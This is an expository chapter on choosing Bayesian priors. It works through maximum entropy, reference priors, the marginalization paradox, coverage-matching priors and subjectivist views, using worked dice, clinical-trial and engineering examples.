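Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its largest value, log n, when all n outcomes are equally probable. For a fair die that is log 6, about 1.79 with natural logarithms. With no constraint except that the probabilities add up to 1, maximum entropy therefore gives the same uniform prior as the principle of indifference.

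Now suppose the analyst also knows the expected value F of some function f of the outcome. To maximise H under both constraints, attach a Lagrange multiplier to each one and maximise

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ − α(Σ pᵢ − 1) + λ(Σ pᵢ f(xᵢ) − F)

Setting the derivative with respect to pᵢ to zero gives −log pᵢ − 1 − α + λf(xᵢ) = 0, and so

pᵢ = exp(λf(xᵢ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(λf(xᵢ))

The divisor Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and λ takes the value that gives the required expectation. Entropy is a concave function of the probabilities, so this solution is the maximum. Each further expectation constraint adds a term λₖfₖ(xᵢ) to the exponent. A redundant constraint gets a multiplier of zero and does not change the distribution. If the constraints contradict each other, the equations have no solution.

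Jaynes's standard illustration is a die whose expected score is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. With f(x) = x, each face is more probable than the one below it by the same factor, e^λ. The factor that gives a mean of 4.5 is about 1.449 (λ = 0.371), which fixes all six probabilities:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

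The maximum entropy distribution for a six-sided die with a mean of 4.5 has an entropy of 1.61. A die that shows only 4 and 5, equally often, has the same mean but an entropy of 0.69. Choosing that distribution would rule out four faces without any evidence against them.

Jaynes used maximum entropy to choose a prior and Bayes' theorem to update it with data. In one example, an impurity atom could sit at any of many positions in a crystal, and earlier X-ray experiments had shown that the average of a certain cosine of the position was 0.3. Maximum entropy turns that average into a prior over positions, which Bayes' theorem can then update using a count of the neutrons the crystal reflects. Jaynes also used the width of the distribution to judge how far to trust a prediction. An average of 0.3 hardly narrows down the probability of a reflection, which has an expected value of 0.48 and a standard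 deviation of 0.35. With an average of 0.95, the expected value would be 0.09 and the standard deviation 0.12.

### Uniform, exponential and normal

For a continuous unknown, the entropy formula uses an integral instead of a sum, and maximizing it gives several familiar distributions. *Maximum entropy distributions* (2017), a university text, summarizes these cases.

| What the analyst knows | Distribution with the greatest entropy |
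|---|---|
| The unknown lies between a and b | Uniform on that range |
| The unknown is positive and has mean m | Exponential, with density (1/m) exp(−x/m) |
| The unknown has mean μ and variance σ² | Normal |

The exponential form of the maximum-entropy density explains the uniform, exponential and normal cases. With no expectations to match, the exponent is zero and the density is flat. A constraint on the mean puts x in the exponent, and a constraint on the variance puts (x − μ)² there. If the unknown can be any real number and only its mean is known, no maximum-entropy distribution exists, because widening the distribution always raises the entropy.

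Maximum entropy priors can be more informative than they sound. An engineer who knows only that the mean lifetime of a part is ten years gets an exponential prior, which gives a lifetime above 100 years a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A colleague who knows instead that every part lasts at least a year and that the geometric mean is ten years, which is a constraint on the average of the logarithm, gets a power law, which gives the same event a probability of 0.14. Both have maximised entropy correctly. In practice an engineer seldom knows either average exactly, and a rough sense that parts last "about ten years" does not determine which average to constrain.

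### What the justifications prove

Jaynes's original argument rested on Shannon's theorem. Shannon asked for a measure of uncertainty that changes continuously with the probabilities, increases with the number of equally probable outcomes, and gives the same total however one splits a choice into stages. For a fair die, learning whether the score is odd and then which of the three remaining faces came up should remove as much uncertainty as learning the face at once, and log 2 + log 3 = log 6. Shannon proved that only −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, up to a constant multiple, meets these conditions. The theorem picks out a measure of uncertainty but does not prove that a person ought to choose the most uncertain distribution available.

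Graham Wallis suggested to Jaynes an argument that avoids the idea of uncertainty altogether. Divide the total probability into a large number N of equal grains and scatter them blindly over the n outcomes, each grain being equally likely to land on any of them. If the result violates the constraints, throw it away and scatter again. The number of ways to get n₁ grains on the first outcome, n₂ on the second and so on is

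W = N! / (n₁! n₂! … nₙ!)

As N grows, (1/N) log W approaches the entropy of the distribution, so the result that can arise in the most ways is the one with the greatest entropy. Wolfgang Gatterbauer's lecture slides, *Maximum Entropy* (2025), describe the argument as "just combinatorics, and limits". The argument also assumes indifference over the list of outcomes, because the blind scattering treats every outcome alike.

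The same count works for real rolls. Jaynes's concentration theorem gives the proportion of all sequences of 1,000 rolls averaging 4.5 whose observed frequencies have an entropy H close to the greatest possible value, H_max. If M is the number of rolls, 2M(H_max − H) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, here with four degrees of freedom (six faces, less one for the fixed total and one for the fixed mean). For 95% of the sequences, the entropy lies between 1.609 and the maximum of 1.614. Nearly all the sequences therefore have frequencies close to those in the table.

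This is a theorem about the number of sequences, and it becomes a prediction only if the sequences are about equally probable. A die whose maker shaved one pair of faces may average 4.5 and still produce frequencies quite different from those of the maximum entropy distribution. Jaynes accepted this. He claimed that the distribution is overwhelmingly the most likely to appear if the analyst has included every constraint that operates in the experiment, and he thought failures were useful because they reveal a missing constraint. His best example was the physicist Willard Gibbs's method for predicting heat capacities, which Jaynes read as entropy maximisation. By 1900 its predictions were known to be wrong. The missing constraint was that energy comes in discrete levels, which became part of quantum theory. Maximum entropy is therefore a good way to find out that one's information is incomplete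 if there are enough data to expose the error, but four rolls are too few.

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to justify the method without relying on entropy as a measure of anything. They proposed axioms for any sensible procedure that updates an earlier distribution q to a new distribution p satisfying given expectations. The answer must be unique and must not depend on the coordinates. Separate information about two independent systems must give the same result whether the systems are treated separately or together, and information about one subset of outcomes must not change the relative probabilities within another. They concluded that the only procedure satisfying these axioms is to minimise the relative entropy, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ). If q is uniform, this is the same as maximising entropy.

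Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviewed these proofs and found them flawed or dependent on unreasonably strong assumptions. One example is the axiom about independent systems. The joint distribution of two systems should obviously be the product of the separate ones if the analyst knows that the systems are unrelated, but this is much less obvious if the analyst merely has no information about a connection. Uffink showed that a family of rules meets the reasonable part of the requirements. Each rule maximises a Rényi entropy, (1/(1 − r)) log Σ pᵢʳ, which approaches Shannon's entropy as r approaches 1.

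The choice within this family changes the answer. With r = 2, the probabilities for the die with mean 4.5 rise in equal steps from 0.024 for a one to 0.310 for a six. With Shannon's entropy, these two probabilities are 0.054 and 0.347. Defenders of Shannon's entropy have replied that r must take the same value in every problem and that consistency then selects Shannon's entropy. They can also point out that, in 1,000 rolls, the Shannon frequencies can arise in tens of millions of times as many ways as the frequencies for r = 2. This is a strong reason to prefer Shannon's entropy for repeated rolls of a die one has no reason to think peculiar. It is a weaker reason for a prior on a quantity that takes a single value, such as the effect of a drug, because there is no sequence to count.

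### The base measure

When an integral replaces the sum, the choice of scale matters again, because −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx changes when the analyst describes x on another scale. With no constraints, maximum entropy would give the clinic a prior flat on p if it worked with p, but flat on p² if it worked with p².

Jaynes pointed out that Shannon's theorem covers only discrete distributions, so nobody had ever derived the integral formula. He went back to a discrete set of points and let them become denser. The limit is

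H = −∫ p(x) log(p(x)/m(x)) dx

where m(x) describes how densely the points lie at x. Because p and m convert to another scale in the same way, their ratio doesn't change, and neither does H. The solution becomes m(x) exp(λ₁f₁(x) + …) / Z.

With no constraints, the solution is m itself. Critics therefore call the method circular, because the analyst must already have a prior for complete ignorance before using the method to express ignorance. Jaynes agreed that m was this prior, and he derived it from transformation groups. He thought a theory of inference needs the idea of complete ignorance just as arithmetic needs zero.

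This answers the charge of circularity where a convincing group of transformations exists. Elsewhere the choice of m still affects the result. Suppose the clinic knows from earlier drugs that the expected recovery rate is 0.3, and wants the probability that the new drug works for more than half of patients. If m is flat on p, the probability is 0.21. If m is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), it is 0.25. Jaynes himself chose the Haldane prior for a success probability, but with that m no maximum entropy distribution exists. The factor exp(λp) leaves infinite mass near 0 and 1, and the entropy keeps rising as the distribution approaches a 70% chance that the drug never works and a 30% chance that it always does.

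Discrete problems contain a hidden base measure too, because the plain entropy formula gives every outcome on the list equal weight. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that the answer depends on this list even when the constraint stays the same. In a version with 14 outcomes, a player rolls a die and, on a 2, 3, 4 or 5, also draws a red, green or blue card. A 1 or a 6 ends the turn. Suppose the player knows that the expected score on the die is 3.5. The uniform distribution over the 14 outcomes satisfies this constraint, so it has the greatest entropy, and it gives a six a probability of 1/14. Someone who lists only the faces gets 1/6 from the same information about the die. A defender of maximum entropy can set the base measure m so that each face has the same weight, divided among the cards where they are drawn, and nearly everyone would. But that choice relies on knowledge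 about dice and cards that the entropy formula does not contain.

### An odd roll

Suppose someone knows only that the expected score of a die is 3.5. The maximum entropy distribution is then uniform. A friend looks at the die and reports that the score is odd. Two ways of using this report give different distributions.

| Face | Before the report | Bayes' theorem | "Odd" added as a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
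| 1 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 2, 4 and 6 (each) | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Under Bayes' theorem the expected score falls to 3, whereas maximising entropy under both constraints keeps it at 3.5, which requires favouring the 5.

The two calculations answer different questions. Before the report, 3.5 was what the person expected of the next roll, and the report gives them good reason to expect something else. If they had learned separately that the odd rolls of this die average 3.5, the constraint would still apply, and 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47 would be sensible. The analyst has to judge whether each constraint still holds after the report, since the formalism does not settle that.

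Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a more general conflict in 1971. Suppose a person knows only that a die has six faces, and expects to learn its mean score. Maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/3 that the next roll is a 3 or a 4. If the person then learns that the mean is 4.5, maximum entropy gives 0.28, and it gives less than 1/3 for every mean except 3.5. But anyone who updates by Bayes' theorem must have a present probability equal to the average of the probabilities they expect to have later. That average can be 1/3 only if the person is already certain that the mean is 3.5. Someone who is unsure of the mean therefore cannot use maximum entropy both before and after learning it and remain consistent with Bayes' theorem.

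Seidenfeld extended this result by proving that the two methods agree when the earlier distribution is uniform and every constraint reports only that some event has occurred. He also showed that the conflict returns when one updates an earlier distribution by minimising relative entropy and the new information is a changed ratio between the probabilities of two events. Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem is an example. A soldier is equally likely to be in any of four areas, two belonging to the Red army and two to the Blue. She then hears by radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the first Red area. Minimising relative entropy raises her probability of being in Blue territory from 0.50 to 0.53, although the message seems to concern only the Red side. Any odds other than even would also have raised it, so she could have known in advance that almost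 any such message would do so.

In one reply from defenders, *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni noted that the background information already makes the expected score halfway between the lowest and the highest, and concluded that Friedman and Shimony had demonstrated "precisely the consistency with Bayes' equation". This reply accepts Friedman and Shimony's mathematics, but it does not allow for a person who thinks that the die may be loaded but does not know in which direction.

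Jaynes gave a deeper answer in 1978. A statement that the expected score is 4.5 describes a probability distribution, not an event. It can serve as a constraint, but it has no prior probability, so we cannot condition on it using Bayes' theorem. A statement that 1,000 rolls averaged 4.5 describes an event, so we can condition on it, but it is not a constraint on the distribution for one roll. On this view, Friedman and Shimony averaged over probabilities that do not exist. That removes the contradiction for someone who uses maximum entropy once, to set up a prior. It is less convincing for someone waiting for a message, because a message is an event, and Judy Benjamin can reasonably ask beforehand what the radio is likely to report.

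A later defence, *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics*, argues that critics of the Judy Benjamin answer misapply independence assumptions to the problem. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, derives both the minimum relative entropy principle and Bayes's rule from a modified version of Jaynes's axioms. Despite this common derivation, the analyst has to decide whether a piece of news is an event or a constraint, and the resulting probabilities depend on that decision.

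### When the average comes from a few rolls

Jaynes's distinction is a problem for the most common use of the method. People rarely know an expected value, so they set it equal to the average of their data. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this kind of step a constraint rule. He argues that Jaynes's justification for the usual rule is unsatisfactory, and that the choice of rule is crucial to the dispute about whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes' theorem.

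With few data the difference is large. Suppose someone rolls an unfamiliar die four times and the scores average 4.5. A fair die averages at least that much in about 16% of such trials. If the analyst treats 4.5 as the expected score, maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.35 for a six on the next roll, as in the table for the loaded die. A Bayesian analyst might instead start with a flat prior over the six unknown probabilities, which carries as much weight as six imaginary rolls, one for each face. The expected score after the four rolls is then (6 × 3.5 + 4 × 4.5)/10, or 3.9. After 1,000 rolls with the same average it would be 4.49, so treating the sample average as the expected score would cause little error.

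Maximum entropy has been most successful in problems where a measured average nearly equals the expectation. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006) traces the method to statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with enormous numbers of particles. Jaynes estimated that the quantities physicists predict there have a typical relative uncertainty of about one part in a trillion, so a measured average can be used as the expectation.

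The clinic's trial has only two possible outcomes, so constraining the expected recovery rate to 1 in 4 fixes both probabilities, and maximizing entropy adds nothing. The fifth patient's probability of recovery is 0.25, the same as under the Haldane prior. But the analyst has treated 0.25 as known, so there is no posterior distribution to show that the true rate is still very uncertain after four patients.

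Applying maximum entropy to whole sequences of outcomes and then updating with Bayes' theorem avoids constraint rules, but it fails for a different reason. With no constraints, every sequence gets the same probability, which is the assignment that left the clinic unable to learn from its first four patients. *The zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* cites Jaynes's "poorly informed robot", which makes the same assignment and so always gives the next outcome a probability of one half.

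Adding an expected value as a constraint does not make it possible to learn from past trials. Jaynes showed that if the only constraint is the expected number of successes in n trials, every record with r successes gets a probability of p^r (1 − p)^(n−r), which is the ordinary model of independent trials with a known success probability p. He regarded this result as a merit, since without information about correlations between trials, one should not assume any. But learning from frequencies depends on such correlations. One patient's recovery is evidence about the next patient only if the analyst thinks the two results have something in common, such as the unknown strength of the drug. To adopt Jaynes's distribution is to be certain that the trials so far have no bearing on the next one, which is a strong belief to derive from having no information.

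The analyst can apply the principle to the distribution of the success probability instead of the distribution of records. With a flat base measure and no constraints, this gives a Beta(1, 1) prior, which lets earlier patients' outcomes change the prediction for later ones, though the analyst is again choosing a base measure. The analyst can also put the missing belief into the constraints. For five patients, the analyst can require each possible number of recoveries, from zero to five, to have probability 1/6. Maximum entropy then divides each 1/6 equally among the records with that number of recoveries, and after one recovery in four, the fifth patient's probability of recovery is 1/3. This is Laplace's answer, and the constraint is the assumption Bayes made in his Scholium.

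## Reference priors and the information in an experiment

Maximum entropy needs a base measure, and transformation groups supply one only where a problem has convincing symmetries. In 1979 José Bernardo proposed using the prior under which the analyst expects to learn the most from the data, a rule that needs only a model of the experiment. Someone who already knows a lot about a quantity expects to learn little from measuring it, so a prior that leaves the most to learn should contain the least information. Bernardo and James Berger developed this idea into the reference prior, the best-known tool of what its users call objective Bayesian analysis. They also judge priors by whether 95% credible intervals contain the truth about 95% of the time, a test on which Jeffreys did not rely.

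### Expected information

Data teach an analyst something to the extent that the posterior differs from the prior. Bernardo measured this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(posterior/prior) under the posterior. It is zero when the data change nothing. Nobody knows before the experiment which data will appear, so the expected information averages the divergence over all possible data x, weighted by the probability p(x) that the model and the prior together give them:

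I(π) = ∫ p(x) [ ∫ π(θ | x) log( π(θ | x) / π(θ) ) dθ ] dx

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. For one toss of a coin that lands heads with unknown probability p, three priors compare as follows:

| Prior on p | Expected information from one toss |
|---|---|
| Flat | 0.28 bits |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 0.44 bits |
| Half the mass on p = 0, half on p = 1 | 1 bit |

For one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the prior that maximises the expected information about p puts probability 1/2 on p = 0 and 1/2 on p = 1. A toss has two outcomes, so it can convey at most one bit. It conveys a full bit only if heads and tails are equally likely beforehand and p determines the outcome, which requires p to be 0 or 1. For two tosses, the maximising prior puts probability 0.44 on p = 0, 0.44 on p = 1 and 0.12 on p = 1/2.

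These priors do not describe ignorance. Someone who holds the best prior for one toss is certain that the coin has two heads or two tails, and someone who used the same prior for a recovery rate would think it impossible for exactly one of four patients to recover. Someone who holds the best prior for two tosses, and sees one head and one tail, becomes certain that the coin is exactly fair. With so little data, a prior can maximize the information expected from the experiment by excluding almost every possibility in advance.

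### Unlimited data

Bernardo avoided this problem by imagining the whole experiment repeated k times and letting k grow without limit. Endless repetition would reveal the exact value of θ, so he called the information expected in that limit the "missing information". Physicists have since used the idea in searches at particle colliders, as in *Reference priors for high energy physics* (2010).

For one unknown and a smooth model, the limit leads back to Jeffreys. The expected information equals the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior. After many repetitions the posterior is close to a normal distribution with variance 1/(k I(θ)), where I(θ) is the Fisher information from one run of the experiment. A normal distribution with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πe v). Substituting this gives

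expected information ≈ ½ log(k/(2πe)) + ∫ π(θ) log( √I(θ) / π(θ) ) dθ

The first term grows with k but is the same for every prior. The second is Jaynes's entropy for a continuous unknown, with √I(θ) as the base measure, and it is greatest when the prior is proportional to √I(θ). The reference prior is therefore the Jeffreys prior, and the planned experiment supplies the base measure that Jaynes had to derive from symmetry. Compared with an analyst who has the Jeffreys prior, one with a flat prior expects to learn 0.2 bits less about a success probability from a large trial, and the doctor whose prior was Beta(10, 10) expects to learn 1.8 bits less.

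In the limit, the missing information about a continuous quantity is infinite, because no finite amount of data fixes every decimal place. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The formal definition of reference priors*, therefore compare the missing information under different priors. On every bounded range of θ, a reference prior must, as k grows, leave at least as much missing information as any rival. The prior must also be "permissible", which means that it satisfies two conditions. Its posterior must be proper for all possible data. The posteriors from versions of the prior cut off at wider and wider bounds must also approach the posterior from the full prior, on average over the data that the cut-off priors predict.

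An example by Fraser, Monette and Ng, which Berger and colleagues use, shows why this average matters. The points of a branching tree are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that point θ has branches up to 2θ and 2θ + 1 and down to θ/2, rounded down. A counter starts at an unknown point and moves along one of its three branches, each with probability 1/3. We see only where it lands. Under a flat prior, the three points it could have come from are equally probable. Two of them lie above the landing point, so the flat prior gives a probability of 2/3 that the counter moved down. But the counter moves down only one time in three, wherever it starts. The flat prior is not permissible here, but the prior 1/θ is, and it gives a probability of about 1/3.

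Berger and colleagues also give a formula that works for models without a usable Fisher information. The analyst chooses any convenient starting prior, generates k data sets with θ as the true value, and records the posterior density at θ given all k data sets. The height of the reference prior at θ is, up to a constant, the exponential of the average log density over repeated simulations. Values of θ that could be estimated precisely from data therefore receive more prior density. A computer can carry out these steps, so an analyst can find the prior even when the model is too complicated for algebra.

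It isn't always clear what "ever more data" means. For the time series governed by the multiple ρ, an analyst who imagines many separate series of the planned length gets the Jeffreys prior again. The analyst can instead imagine a single series that never ends. Kass and Wasserman report that this gives a prior proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ²) if ρ must lie between −1 and 1, and a prior with all its mass at the ends of the allowed range if that range extends further.

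For independent observations, the reference prior is the same however many the analyst plans to take. Berger and colleagues list this among the properties that any sensible method should have. Abbott and Machta (2023), in *Far from Asymptopia*, consider it a defect, because the amount of data determines which values of a parameter anyone can tell apart. They recommend the discrete prior for the data actually planned, mainly for models with many parameters, where reaching the limit may require an impossible amount of data. One of their arguments uses a game in which you choose a prior, an opponent then chooses the true θ, and you lose according to how far your predictions diverge from those of the true θ. The discrete prior minimises your worst loss. For one coin toss, however, the flat prior does equally well, because it predicts heads with probability 1/2, as does the discrete prior, which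 allows only two-headed and two-tailed coins. The argument therefore supports that prediction but gives no reason to believe that a coin has two heads or two tails.

### Parameters of interest and nuisance parameters

Most models have several unknowns. Maximising the missing information about all of them together gives Jeffreys's general rule, which he rejected for a mean and a standard deviation. A 1948 problem from Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott shows that the rule can fail badly.

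Suppose a clinic tests the precision of its blood pressure monitor by taking two readings from each of n patients. Patient i has an unknown true pressure μᵢ, and every reading has the same unknown error variance σ². For each patient, the sum of the squared deviations of the two readings from their average has expected value σ². The total over all patients, s², is therefore close to nσ² when n is large, so s²/n is a good estimate of σ².

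The information matrix has 2/σ² on its diagonal for each patient and 4n/σ² for σ, so the general rule gives a prior proportional to 1/σ^(n+1). Every extra patient adds a factor 1/σ, which favours small values of σ. The posterior mean of σ² is then s²/(2n − 2), and as n grows the posterior concentrates around half the true variance. With 100 patients and a true variance of 25, s² would be about 2,500, and the posterior mean would be 12.6 with a standard deviation of 1.3.

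Bernardo's remedy was to choose a parameter of interest, here σ, and deal with the nuisance parameters first. The analyst holds σ fixed and finds the reference prior for the patients' true pressures, which is flat. Because σ is fixed, the factors 1/σ that made the general rule fail are constants and drop out. The analyst then averages the likelihood over the flat prior, which removes the true pressures and leaves a model for σ alone that depends only on the n differences between paired readings. The reference prior for σ in that model is 1/σ. The posterior mean becomes s²/(n − 2), or 25.5 in the example, which converges to the true value. Jeffreys had reached the same prior by deciding to treat location parameters separately, whereas here it follows from the choice of σ as the parameter of interest.

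Wen and Li (2026) give a medical example in *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data*, where patients are treated on both of a pair of organs, such as the eyes. The model has a response rate for each group of patients and one parameter for how closely the two organs' responses agree. Only patients with at least one response provide information about agreement, so a trial gives more information about it when response rates are high. The general Jeffreys prior therefore favours high response rates, to a degree that depends on the relative sizes of the groups. The reference prior has neither this preference nor this dependence on group sizes. In simulations with small samples, their Bayesian methods had more accurate coverage than the usual large-sample intervals.

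The disadvantage of the stepwise method is that the prior depends on the question. Suppose a trial measures the fall in blood pressure, with mean μ and standard deviation σ among patients. If μ is the parameter of interest, the reference prior is 1/σ. Many trials also report the standardised effect μ/σ. For that parameter, Bernardo's method gives a prior that is proportional, in terms of μ and σ, to

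1 / (σ √(σ² + μ²/2))

An analyst who reports both quantities uses two priors on the same data, and the two posteriors don't correspond to any single state of knowledge. With more than two groups of parameters, the analyst must rank them by importance, and Kass and Wasserman note that different rankings generally produce different priors. Maximising the missing information about only the parameter of interest doesn't avoid the problem, since it typically gives a degenerate prior.

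In his 2006 defence of objective Bayesian analysis, Berger describes a view that objective methods are the best way to report the uncertainty in a particular problem, even if the reports for different problems don't fit together into one coherent system. That is reasonable for someone writing a scientific report, but harder to accept for someone who must make a decision that depends on both μ and μ/σ.

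### The marginalization paradox

A careless prior for a nuisance parameter can do more than bias an estimate. Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1973), in *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference*, showed that it can make two correct-looking calculations from the same information disagree. They returned to the simplest example in a later note, *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*

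An engineer runs two machine parts until they fail and reads their lifetimes, x and y, which are exponentially distributed, from a timer of unknown speed. She wants to know θ, the ratio of the second part's mean lifetime to the first's. The timer's speed is a nuisance parameter, which she describes by φ, the failure rate of the second part per unit of the timer. The ratio of the readings, z = y/x, does not depend on the timer's speed, and its density is θ/(θ + z)².

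Suppose earlier tests show that θ is either 1 or 4, with equal probability, and the two readings are equal, so z = 1. A colleague who hears only the ratio multiplies the prior by the density of z. The weights are 1/4 for θ = 1 and 4/25 for θ = 4, so he gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.61.

The engineer uses both readings. Knowing nothing about the timer, she gives φ a flat prior from zero to infinity. The joint density of the readings is θφ² exp(−φ(θx + y)), and integrating it over φ leaves a posterior for θ proportional to

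prior(θ) × θ/(θ + z)³

The weights are now 1/8 and 4/125, and she gives θ = 1 a probability of 0.80. Her answer depends on the readings only through their ratio, so she would give 0.80 for every pair of equal readings. Her colleague got 0.61 from the ratio alone, even though her answer seems to require no other information. No other prior on θ would make the two methods agree for all data, because their weights differ by a factor of θ + z, which cannot be written as a function of θ times a function of z.

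A proper prior cannot produce this disagreement. Under a proper prior, the probability of θ = 1 given z is the average, over the possible values of x, of the probability given both x and z. If all of those probabilities were 0.80, their average would be 0.80. Under the flat prior on φ, the total weight of the possible values of x is infinite, so the average is undefined. Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, shows that going from "0.80 for every x" to "0.80 given z" amounts to cancelling an infinite factor from the top and bottom of a fraction. He concludes that the engineer's figure is not justified as the probability given z, so the two answers do not conflict.

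The colleague's number is the one to trust. If someone repeatedly picks θ as 1 or 4 with equal probability and generates a ratio each time, θ will be 1 in about 61% of the cases where the ratio is close to 1. Stone and colleagues offered to accept bets on such a simulation from anyone who sided with the engineer.

They also show why the flat prior is a poor approximation to a very wide proper one. If φ has an exponential prior with mean 1/λ, the prior becomes flatter as λ shrinks towards zero. For any fixed readings, the engineer's posterior then approaches the one that gave 0.80. But the readings predicted under this prior shrink in proportion to λ, so the approximation never improves for the data she would expect to see. A proper prior that approaches 1/φ behaves better, and the limiting posterior gives 0.61, in agreement with the colleague.

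Jaynes replied in 1980 that the two people disagree because they have different prior information. A flat prior on φ carries information about the timer that the colleague has not used. Jaynes defended his usual scale prior, here 1/φ, because it leads to the same conclusions about the other parameters as if the scale were absent from the problem. His draft chapter *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994) attributes such paradoxes to the careless use of infinite sets, which should enter a calculation only as limits of finite sets. Wallstrom thinks that Jaynes was right about the infinities, but that his explanation based on different prior information was not entirely successful.

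Jaynes's reply works for the timer, where his transformation groups and Bernardo's method both give 1/φ. It works less well for a normal mean and standard deviation. Jaynes's prior for that problem, 1/σ, becomes flat in σ once the standardised effect μ/σ is held fixed, so it produces the same paradox for μ/σ that the flat prior on φ produced for θ. Bernardo's method avoids the paradox by switching to the other prior when μ/σ is the parameter of interest. Dennis Lindley, who took part in the discussion of the 1973 paper, went further and said that statisticians should give up improper priors altogether. Subjectivists urge the same because they consider such priors incoherent.

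### Intervals with the right coverage

Many objective Bayesians defend a prior by how it performs, without claiming that it represents ignorance. For example, a laboratory might use the same prior in many experiments and report a 95% credible interval each time. If the intervals contain the true value in about 95% of the experiments, whatever that value is, a reader can trust the stated percentage even without sharing the prior.

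Suppose the engineer, now with a reliable clock, runs four parts to failure to estimate a constant failure rate. She reports a lower limit that the rate exceeds with posterior probability 0.95. If her prior is flat on the rate, the true rate exceeds the limit in only 86% of such experiments, rising to 94.5% with 400 parts. If she uses the Jeffreys prior for this experiment, which is proportional to one over the rate, the true rate exceeds the limit in exactly 95% of experiments for any number of parts.

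B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers published a general version of this result in 1963. For one-sided intervals in a smooth model with one unknown parameter, the difference between posterior probability and coverage shrinks like 1/√n under most priors and like 1/n under the Jeffreys prior. The Jeffreys prior does better because it is flat on the scale where different data shift the likelihood but barely change its shape. If the shape is fixed, the uncertainty about the parameter given the data mirrors the variation of the data given the parameter. The advantage is smaller for two-sided intervals, since the errors at the two ends largely cancel in large samples.

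The rate 1/n describes how the error falls as n grows, but does not guarantee a small error for four observations. It also assumes continuous data. A trial with four patients has only five possible results and so only five possible intervals, and their coverage must jump as the recovery rate changes.

With several unknowns, matching coverage no longer determines a single prior. Robert Tibshirani showed in 1989 how to match coverage for a single parameter of interest. The analyst rewrites the nuisance parameters so that the information matrix has zeros between them and the parameter of interest, then takes the square root of that parameter's own information as the prior. Multiplying this prior by any positive function of the nuisance parameters leaves its accuracy in large samples unchanged, but the choice of function can change the answer in small samples. Kass and Wasserman add that the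 matching priors tend to look like the ones the stepwise method would give if the parameter of interest and the nuisance parameter were swapped. In a model with several sources of variance, reference priors match coverage for some rankings of the parameters but not for others.

Some problems with several unknowns allow an exact match between credible and confidence regions. In *Bayesian Simultaneous Credible Bands for Polynomial Regression*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied bands meant to contain a drug's entire dose–response curve. They used a flat prior on the curve's coefficients and a prior proportional to 1/τ on the noise precision, τ = 1/σ². With these priors, the credible band is identical to the standard confidence band for any sample size. Under other priors, the two agree only as the sample grows.

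A prior can give intervals with exactly the right coverage and still not be permissible. Berger and colleagues describe an example in which an unknown location is measured with extremely large errors. A flat prior on the location gives exact coverage, but a flat prior over any bounded range, however wide, is a poor approximation to the unbounded flat prior.

Coverage is a good reason to use a reference prior when a scientist reports many intervals and readers want them to contain the true value as often as stated. It is a weaker reason to believe a particular posterior probability, because coverage averages over all the data that might have appeared, and a reader has one result. Suppose a trial estimates a drug's effect at two standard errors above zero. The flat prior, which has exact coverage here, gives a probability of 0.98 that the drug helps. But if the true effects of similar drugs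 follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the trial's standard error, only 92% of drugs with this result actually help. An analyst who knows about those other drugs can get 0.92 only by putting that knowledge into the prior.

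## Subjective and weakly informative priors

Some analysts reject the aim of expressing ignorance. Subjectivists put everything they know into a prior, while advocates of weakly informative priors deliberately leave some of it out.

### Probability as a person's judgement

Bruno de Finetti, the main founder of modern subjectivism, and Leonard Savage held that a probability measures a person's degree of belief. They required only coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities must not commit them to bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 0.6 probability of recovering and a 0.6 probability of not recovering. She should then accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient recovers, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 if the patient does not. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch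 book. Coherence requires her two probabilities to add up to 1, but it does not favour 0.5 and 0.5 over 0.9 and 0.1.

Subjectivists also doubt that anyone is ever ignorant in the required sense. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, compares two experiments. Joan claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first, and she is right about nine of ten cups. Harry claims he can predict coin tosses by extrasensory perception, and he is right about nine of ten tosses. With a flat prior on the success rate, each has a posterior probability of 0.994 of doing better than chance, but Goldstein is fairly convinced by Joan and unconvinced by Harry.

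He argues that an analyst should write down the beliefs behind this difference. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that Harry has ESP, one in a thousand that the coin is biased or Harry is cheating, and that otherwise he is guessing. If he is not guessing, let his success rate be equally likely to lie anywhere between 1/2 and 1. Nine correct forecasts are then 18.5 times as probable as under guessing. They raise the probability of a biased coin or cheating to 1.8%, and that of ESP to only 0.002%. More correct forecasts would never raise the probability of ESP much above one in a thousand, because they are equally strong evidence of a biased coin or cheating, so she would need a better-controlled experiment. Someone who began with even odds for Joan would reach 95%.

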